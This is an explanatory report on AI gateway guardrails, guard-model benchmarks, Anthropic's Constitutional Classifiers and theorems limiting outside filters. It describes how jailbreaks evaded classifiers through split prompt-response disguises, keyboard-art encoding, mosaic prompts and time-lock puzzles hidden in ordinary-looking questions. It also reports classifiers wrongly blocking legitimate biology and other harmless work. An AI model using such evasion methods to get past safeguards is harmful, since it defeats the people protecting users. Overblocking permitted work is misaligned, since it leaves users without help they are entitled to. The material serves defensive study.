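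A gateway can run several detectors at the same time, so that the total delay is that of the slowest one. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, which does this. Three detectors that took 50, 200 and 500 milliseconds would add 500 milliseconds if run at the same time, instead of 750 in sequence.

If the classifier does not respond, Cloudflare's gateway blocks the request (fails closed) when the customer has set at least one category to "block". If the customer only flags, the request goes through unchecked (fails open). A company that flags everything to study its traffic will therefore have no classifier results for requests sent during an outage.

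### Why streamed answers are hard to screen

A gateway that streams an answer cannot check all of it before the user starts reading, but few users would accept a ten-second wait for the first word. Cloudflare's guardrails do not yet fully support streaming, and what happens depends on which of its two interfaces an application uses. On one, the gateway holds the complete answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. On the other, the REST API, the user receives the full stream whatever the classifier finds, and the gateway only logs the result. An administrator who sets responses about self-harm to "block" could easily make the mistake of believing that the gateway stops these streamed responses.

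An intermediate option is to hold back, check and release the text one short stretch at a time. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) describes this for a gateway from the vendor API7. The gateway ends the stream when it finds a match, but the reader keeps any text already released.

The amount of text checked at once matters because meaning builds up over a sentence. An answer that begins "To build a bomb" looks dangerous until the next words, "disposal robot", appear. Conversely, "pour the first liquid into the second" looks harmless until a later sentence names the liquids. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks whole sentences while the model writes the next ones, and argues that checking every token leads to unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. That conclusion favors the paper's own method, but the bomb disposal example suggests it has some merit.

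Token-by-token checking now takes less computation, though. A guard like Llama Guard has to reread the text at every check. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a streaming version with a small extra classifier attached to the guard model, which judges each new token as it arrives. By the team's own tests, it is only modestly less accurate than the version that reads complete text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which tries to forecast from a partial answer whether the rest will be harmful. The paper also uses a "debounced" rule, so that a momentary alarm does not end the answer. Such a rule would help with the robot, but the reader sees each extra token it waits for.

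### What newer guard models changed

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and it set the pattern of a fixed list of categories and a verdict of safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the four generations of Llama Guard and other guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 43% of them harmless.

| Guard model | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70% |
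| Llama Guard 3 8B (used by Cloudflare) | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 87% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91% |

Llama Guard 3, which Cloudflare uses, scores well behind the leaders here, and the newest Llama Guard scores lower still. Llama Guard 3 mostly errs by missing harmful content, so a company that relies on it should worry more about that than about staff being wrongly blocked. These results are less certain because three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote. One of the three came from the Qwen team, which may have favoured that team's guard.

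Some newer guards let the operator write the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes written rules along with the text it judges, so a quarry could permit questions about explosives that a shop's chatbot should refuse. According to Liao, Cloudflare planned custom categories for its gateway from the start, but the current list has none. Cloudflare's sister product, *AI Security for Apps*, does offer them. A customer describes a topic, and the product scores how relevant each prompt is to it.

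Qwen3Guard handles disagreements about policy differently, by adding a third verdict called "controversial". The Qwen team trained one version of the guard to be strict and another to be lenient, then gave this label to examples on which the two disagreed. An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Which mode scored better depended on the set of prompts. The largest model's F1 was 91% in strict mode and 76% in loose mode on one set, but 69% in strict mode and 83% in loose mode on another.

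The same results show how a maker can make its own product look better. The team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for that model on seven English prompt tests, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0%, by using whichever mode scored better on each test. A company has to choose one mode, and either one alone averages about 86%, slightly behind PolyGuard.

Other guards reason before they give a verdict. Written reasons could help an analyst review an alarm, but Wu and colleagues found that the explanations from three such guards scored at most 15% on word overlap with the passages that made a text unsafe. That score penalises good explanations that use different words, so it probably understates their quality. Writing out the reasoning also delays the verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a guard that weighs the safe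 and unsafe readings in its internal calculations and writes out its reasons only on request.

Identifying the right category of harm is harder than detecting harm. In the TRACE test, gpt-oss-safeguard did best, with an F1 of 62%, while PolyGuard scored 17%, perhaps partly because guards use different lists of categories. Cloudflare's customers choose an action for each category, so if a guard detects a threat but assigns it to the wrong category, Cloudflare can flag content that the customer meant to block.

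Guards have also begun to cover images and sound. Cloudflare's checks only text, so if a response links to a generated image, the gateway does not check the image. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a guard from their company, FutureAGI, that takes in text, images and audio directly. They argue that a transcript loses the tone of voice, which can turn a polite sentence into a threat.

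Guards still have difficulty screening requests that combine media, such as pictures and text. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested 15 guards on collections including SIUO, which pairs harmless pictures with harmless sentences that together make a dangerous request. The guards caught 39% of these requests on average, ranging from 5% for the worst to 73% for the best.

### Testing many guards on the same prompts

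*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised guards and general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers is a guardrail vendor. They tested the systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses. For jailbreaks, they disguised requests in many ways, which produced about 15,500 prompts, and added two public collections.

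| Test | System | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful prompts | gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful responses | Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 86.4% | 12.5% |
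| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plainly harmful text, the best specialised guards matched the general-purpose models and were faster. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. The measured false positive rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, because a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300.

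The researchers also left out borderline prompts, the kind that cause trouble in practice. PolyGuard caught 93% of harmful prompts in their test and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. In the TRACE test, whose harmless prompts came from real conversations, a version of PolyGuard caught about 90% but flagged 9%. *Exstill* (2026) compares its makers' guards with rivals on 72,229 items in six languages. It reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 18% and 29% of harmless content, while the makers' best guard flagged 10%. The makers had reason to prefer tests on which their rivals did badly, but even their own figure is far above anything in the top rows of the table.

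Specialised guards did much worse on jailbreaks. They tended to react to the style of a jailbreak, so they also flagged harmless requests written that way. The median false positive rate was 50% for specialised guards and 14% for general-purpose models. Whether these are errors depends on the operator. A bank might be content to block anyone who sends an encoded request, even for gardening tips, which would make Lakera Guard's 82% false positive rate much less of a fault.

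More than 9,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only ten harmful requests and one harmless one, rewritten in hundreds of ways. A guard that misjudged the harmless request could repeat that error hundreds of times.

Even the best systems failed to catch some kinds of disguised requests. When the researchers drew the letters of a request with keyboard symbols, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half the attacks. Newer general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors but rarely caught more attacks. The comparison excluded Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because other companies cannot install them in front of their own models.

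PIGuard's result on prompt injections is the most encouraging in the table, though the general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because they were instructed to check for harm, not injection. Prompt Guard 2, the injection detector Cloudflare uses, did much worse in a separate test. Shire and Kim found that it caught under half of the injections and flagged 15.2% of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks.

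### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The same kind of error affects people who mention a sensitive subject without meaning harm. *Safety-Flag* includes a sentence from someone who describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, and two of three small general-purpose models flagged it.

Training data are part of the cause. Avinash and colleagues used another AI model to review about 48,000 labelled texts, mostly from public collections. The review changed 21% of the labels, 9,738 from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. Many of the original labels seem to have been based on keywords, so a guard trained on them would also learn to react to keywords. It would even score better for doing so on a test that used such labels.

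To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim trained the detector on harmless prompts that look like attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written in the same style, but most remained on prompts from public collections. A vendor could therefore report, based on its own test, that it had fixed the problem while its customers saw little change.

### Languages other than English

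Meta designed Llama Guard 3 for eight languages, which include Hindi and Thai but not Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. Cloudflare documents no separate treatment for other languages, so the classifier presumably classifies a Japanese prompt without warning the operator that the verdict is less reliable.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to its makers, but 13 languages account for more than 94% of its training examples. For most of the others, it must depend largely on what the underlying model had already learned. Chinese, at least, seems well covered. In the TRACE test, 17 of 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69% on English and 57% on Chinese.

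A guard can also score low in a language because it wasn't built to detect the kind of content being tested. Google built its guard ShieldGemma to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so it was bound to miss most misinformation in any language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. A guard that flags almost nothing also has a very low false positive rate, so *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual test, highlights low false positive rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful prompts.

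### Stacking detectors

Since each guard misses different things, a company may want to run several and act if any of them fires. Each one gives a harmless request another chance to set off an alarm. If *N* detectors each have a false positive rate *f* and their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Five detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each have a combined rate of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. At a million requests a day, a gateway would go from about 10,000 false alarms with one detector to about 49,000 with five. Running the detectors in parallel removes most of the extra delay but doesn't reduce the false alarms.

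Real detectors are not independent. If all five wrongly flagged the same prompts, the total would stay at 1%, and if they never overlapped it would reach 5%. Overlap also affects how many attacks they catch. Five detectors that each caught 60% of attacks would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but far fewer if they all failed on the same disguise.

To keep the total at 1%, the company could tighten each detector to a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, which lowers its recall. It could instead act only when at least two of the five flag the same text, which would cut false alarms to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. That works only for detectors that look for the same thing, because text that triggers a card-number detector wouldn't normally trigger a violence detector.

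A single detector has the same problem when it checks a text in pieces. Cloudflare's gateway splits long prompts and responses into chunks and checks each separately. If each check has a 1% false positive rate, a harmless document of ten chunks would have a 9.6% chance of a false alarm, and a 20-sentence answer checked one sentence at a time would have an 18% chance. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a 2,000-word document that its detector checks in 402 overlapping windows. The formula gives a 98% chance of a false alarm. The true figure should be lower because neighbouring windows share most of their words, but the paper's tests confirm that false alarms increase with length when the threshold stays fixed.

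Under the same assumption, keeping the false-alarm rate for that whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows. A company would need to test several hundred thousand harmless windows to measure a rate that low.

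## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: how well a filter can work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Waibl and colleagues had to leave out of their comparison, provide the strongest evidence that filtering can work. They screen conversations with the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic, the 2026 version flagged one request in 2,000. Testers attacked this version for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a method that got all eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

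*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was designed to stop universal jailbreaks. These are single prompting methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works once is of little use. The most successful tester got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If steps were independent and an attacker had one try at each, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps at that rate would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, though real attackers can try again.

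### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found that the allowed list was essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

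Anthropic then uses a version of its model that has not been trained to refuse to write the training examples, which are questions in every category and answers to them. It translates and rewords these examples or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and also has a model invent new attacks. Contractors supply a pool of harmless questions. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting to collect real attacks.

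Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this material as classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates, at every token of Claude's response, how likely the complete response is to be harmful. Because this check runs during generation, the response can still be streamed to the user, and it stops if the estimate crosses a threshold.

### Testing the first version

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten forbidden questions for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

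One report seemed to have succeeded, but the researchers then found a fault in the software around the classifier that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Any gateway that streams responses could have the same fault, however good its detector.

The prototype was hard to get past, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That made it too strict for a commercial product.

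Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the study, reports a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had dropped prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

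In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people got past at least one of the eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

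The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic points out that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Five days might be long enough to do both if someone is monitoring the system.

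### What the successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the first version's main weakness to its two separate classifiers. Attackers could disguise an exchange so that the prompt and the response each looked harmless on their own. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. That variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

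The successor's first change was to classify each response together with its prompt. A reply about "food flavourings" is easier to recognise as code if the classifier also has the prompt that set up the code. This used 50% more computing than the old pair, because a larger model had to process every response.

The second change reduced the compute required. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only triggers a second check, which the user never notices.

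In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses values that Claude already computes. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of these values, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a mid-sized open model, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

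An answer that is harmless for three sentences and harmful in the fourth is labelled "harmful" throughout, so ordinary training penalises the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. Any filter for streamed text has this problem. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the error at each token *t* in proportion to exp(*z*_*t*), where *z*_*t* is the probe's score there. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the harmless opening has little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

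When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

Suppose a farmer's question about pesticides scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the farmer would get an answer. The combination works well because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads Claude's internal values while the classifier reads the text, and their scores on attacks were less alike than those of two text classifiers. Combining them therefore avoids some of the problems with stacking similar detectors.

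Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a method as a serious breach if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
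| Prompt and response judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first (final version) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on breaches is weaker. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four breaches on average, and one or none more than a tenth of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the evidence supports the general approach more strongly than the final version's lead. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

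Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one, but most of that drop did not come from the new design. The 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, measured in a small sample. When the researchers rebuilt the old design and measured it in the same way as the others, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

The 0.05% is still a very good figure. It comes from running the final version in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. On the imaginary gateway with a million requests a day, it would mean about 500 flagged requests, some of which might be real attacks, while a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms. Nobody can calculate recall from the same traffic, because nobody knows which attacks the classifiers missed.

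### Why a company gateway would struggle to match this

Anthropic's classifiers look for content about a few kinds of weapon that most people never ask about. A company gateway may have to look for customers' data, injected instructions, insults and unsupported promises, which are much closer to everyday work. The company also needs a stricter standard of success, because leaking even one customer's bank details is a failure, while Anthropic can tolerate a jailbreak that answers one question in eight.

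When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it used a broader filter for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and had a less capable model answer the flagged requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% is an upper limit and counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

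The launch version of Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained it. In testing, this cut the number of biology-related questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The update helped patients with questions about lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

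A gateway also cannot run the probe that let Anthropic's final version use so little compute, because the probe needs the model's activations and an outside provider sends only text. A company that hosts open-weight models on its own machines could train probes for those models.

PayPal's gateway serves more than 100 models from many vendors and would need a separate probe for each, because a probe's learned weights fit one model's activations. Anthropic had to cover only the Claude family. The separate text classifier should transfer better between models. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that guarded different Claude models, reasoning that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

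Money may be the easiest condition to match. The bounty programme for the prototype paid out $95,000 and the public challenge $55,000, which a large bank could afford. It would be harder to find a capable model that hasn't been trained to refuse, hundreds of skilled testers, and staff who can turn each discovery into new training data. The company would also have to repeat the tests as its applications changed.

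Parts of the design don't require any of this. Any gateway that sees both the prompt and the response can judge them together, and can run a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. A company can also write down what its staff are allowed to ask, with examples, before it tunes a detector to catch the rest.

### Screening the same request twice

When a company sends requests to a provider such as Anthropic, its own gateway may screen them first, and the provider's classifiers then screen them again with access to different information.

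| Information | Company gateway | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which employee is asking, and through which application | Yes | Often only that the request came from the company |
| What counts as confidential in this company | Yes, if someone has listed it | No |
| The same person's requests to other providers | Yes | No |
| The model's internal signals | No | Yes |
| Attacks on the provider's other customers | No | Yes |

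What the first row describes can weaken the provider's monitoring. PayPal's gateway, for example, makes calls with its own provider credentials on behalf of thousands of engineers. If one of them repeatedly tried jailbreaks, the provider might see only a few odd requests in a large company's traffic, unless the gateway passed on some identifier. The gateway could trace the requests to that engineer, but it might not recognise them as jailbreaks. An investigator would therefore need to combine the gateway's record of who sent the requests with the provider's evidence that they were jailbreaks.

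The provider's classifiers do little about risks specific to the company. A classifier that screens for weapons content will let through a prompt that contains the client list. The classifiers also protect only that provider's models, so there is no second check when the gateway routes a request to an open-weight model on the company's own servers. A sensible gateway policy would be stricter for such models.

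Two layers also produce two sets of false alarms, and the company controls only those at the gateway. A security analyst whose application has an exemption there can still trigger the provider's filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. Anthropic had by then reduced these interventions by 85% for medical and biology questions and by roughly 60% per session for some users' cybersecurity work.

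A company can also ask the provider for different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

The provider's actions can be hard to track from the gateway. If a classifier diverts a request from Fable 5 to a weaker model, a gateway that logs only the requested model will record the wrong one. At the June launch, Anthropic also announced safeguards that would make Fable 5's answers less effective, without telling the user, when it was used to develop competing models. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and later made them visible. In a blog post of 10 June, the software developer Simon Willison said he thought this was the first time Anthropic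 had announced silent interventions (Willison, 2026). To a team behind a gateway, such an intervention would probably look as if the model had become worse.

### Anthropic's pause over its own filters

Fable 5's safeguards ran into trouble within weeks, when a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. The model was back by 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Because Anthropic already knew about the attack, this figure gives little indication of how the classifier would do against a new one.

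In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

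The pause is consistent with the results of Cunningham and colleagues, who tested a filter for one group of dangers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much less capable model than those Anthropic is now holding back. Each miss does more harm when the model can give an attacker more help, so a filter that was good enough for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's, even if it works as well as before.

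This gives a company reason to retest its guardrails whenever it adds a stronger model, even if the detectors and their thresholds have not changed. It can follow Anthropic's approach on a small scale and keep the new model out of the gateway's registry until the tests are finished.

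## A mathematical limit on filters that stand outside the model

Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak for its newest filter, but that doesn't prove that none exists. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, there are harmful prompts that no outside filter with much less computing power than the model can tell from harmless ones.

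An outside filter has access to the text going in and out, but not to the model's weights or internal calculations. Most company gateways have only this access. The six researchers, who include the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, drew the broad conclusion that nobody can separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment by putting a simple filter in front of a more capable model. The version published at a machine-learning conference, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), kept the main theorems but took a more modest title and moved that argument to an appendix.

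### What the theorems cover

| What the filter does | Filters the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmful prompts | Those with much less computing power than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Blocks harmful prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret | Even those with more computing power than the model | One-way functions exist |
| Blocks harmful answers | Even those with more computing power than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm appears only later |
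| Rewrites prompts | Those that make only certain kinds of edits | Some watermark survives those edits |

A one-way function is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. The result that relies on it describes a model with a hidden back door, where a more powerful filter would not help. The result therefore matters most to a company that downloads a model of doubtful origin.

The theorem about answers concerns only harm that is hard to judge from the text, because a filter is easy to build for harm that is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. The theorem does not cover a card number in an answer, which is easy to recognise.

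Rewording every prompt may not destroy a hidden message. Some watermarks, which are hidden marks in a text, survive editing. If a watermark can survive the gateway's edits, a hidden instruction can too.

### How the proof works

The proof hides a forbidden request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to open. In a small example, the solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeats these steps, reaching 16 after ten squarings. Anyone who doesn't know that 77 is 7 × 11 has to do all ten. Someone who knows the factors can multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16.

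In general, the solution is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *r* is the starting number, *t* is the number of squarings and *n* is the product of two secret primes. In a real puzzle *n* is so large that nobody can find the primes. Extra processors don't help either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The argument then has four steps.

1. The attacker locks the forbidden request in a puzzle and makes the puzzle look like random digits.
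2. A program that writes ordinary questions needs random digits to choose between possible words. The attacker supplies the disguised puzzle instead, and the program writes an ordinary-looking question.
3. The filter reads the question. To notice anything wrong, it would have to tell the puzzle from truly random digits, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model works back from the words to the digits, opens the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

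The researchers designed the model in step 4 for the proof, and Ball and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that its behaviour may be contrived. It answers almost all ordinary prompts as a normal model would, so a company that tested it on such prompts would probably notice nothing. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside filter has to work for every model, because the filter's owner can't look inside the model, and so one counterexample is enough. They add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have a history of becoming real. In 2016, thieves used such a weakness to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

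The proof has three limits. It requires harmless prompts to vary, because the puzzle is hidden in the choice among them. A form with five fixed questions offers too few choices to hide it. The proof also assumes that nobody can speed up repeated squaring, which decades of experience support but no one has proved. Finally, a large enough quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle, and the researchers have not yet extended the theorem about prompts to newer kinds that might resist one.

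The proof's remaining limit is that it covers only filters with much less computing power than the model. If the puzzle takes *t* steps to open, the proof covers filters limited to far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to well under a million steps. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation. Ball and colleagues point out that the largest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are significantly larger, but this doesn't settle whether the gap is wide enough for the theorem to apply.

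Cruder attacks already exploit the gap. In a small test by the same team, 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard 2 undisguised, and 66% to 88% got past it when the researchers disguised them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that other researchers, inspired by the theorem, got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A somewhat stronger filter could have read these disguises, so they show that attackers can use the gap but not that real attacks are undetectable.

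### Problems that more computing cannot solve

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter, however powerful, can judge meaning in general. Suppose a company forbids programs that delete its files, and a program runs a long search and deletes the files only if the search ends. To judge this program, the filter has to determine whether the search ever ends. That question is undecidable, which means that no method can answer it for every possible program. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about what a program will do.

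Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and prompts have limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not, and every filter for it misjudges infinitely many texts. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, but no general method can build it.

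Glukhov and colleagues' other argument, that a user can assemble forbidden content from harmless parts, matters more for a company gateway. They call this attack a mosaic prompt. Their main example is ransomware, whose separate functions can each be ordinary code. A company's secrets can leak in the same way. An employee might ask an internal assistant which firm the lawyers recently checked for conflicts of interest, which staff have moved to a new project, and when the board next meets. Each answer may be permitted, but together they could reveal an unannounced takeover.

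Even with a perfect detector, a gateway that checks each request alone can't stop this attack, because each of the three questions is acceptable on its own. Checking earlier turns doesn't help if the employee asks each question in a new conversation, on a different day or through a different application.

The attack works only if the user knows how to divide the task and combine the answers. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret word to someone who doesn't already know it.

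### Some attacks or most attacks

All these theorems are about the worst case. They prove that some attacks must get through or that some texts must be misjudged, but they don't show how many, or how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. Quanta Magazine's article ends by suggesting that there will always be a way around any protections a company builds. That goes further than the theorem about prompts, which shows that a weak filter can't protect every possible model but leaves open whether a particular filter can protect a particular model.

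Amer and colleagues show that a filter can perform far better on average than in the worst case. Suppose a list contained the texts that make up more than 99% of a gateway's traffic, each with a correct verdict. A filter that let through only the permitted texts on the list would never pass a forbidden text and would wrongly block less than 1% of traffic, even under an undecidable policy. Nobody could compile such a list for a real gateway, but the example shows that a filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely be wrong in use.

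A low average error rate is also limited evidence of security, because attackers choose their texts. If α is the share of requests that come from attackers, σ the share of those that succeed and λ the minimum cost of each success, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ. The imaginary gateway receives 100 attacks among a million daily requests. If each success costs $10,000 and 5% of attacks succeed, the company loses $50,000 a day. If attackers find a disguise that works 90% of the time, the loss rises to $900,000 a day. The share of all requests that the filter wrongly passes rises only from 0.0005% to 0.009%, a change that would be easy to overlook on a chart of overall accuracy.

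### What it costs to narrow the gap

**Refusing unreadable text.** A gateway can block encoded passages and long strings of random characters. This would stop many of the disguised prompts used today, but it would also block developers who paste in security certificates, and perhaps customers who write in a language the filter handles badly. It would not stop the attack in the proof, whose prompts read like ordinary questions. The strictest version would allow only approved prompts and answers, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then work like a large lookup table.

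If the company gave the filter as much computing power as the model, it would have to pay roughly twice as much for each request. Users might also wait about twice as long, because extra processors can't speed up the puzzle. Using a weaker outside filter to send only suspicious requests to the more powerful one would not avoid this cost, since the prompts in the proof don't look suspicious to a weaker filter. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be trustworthy, and a company that had such a system could use it in place of the model.

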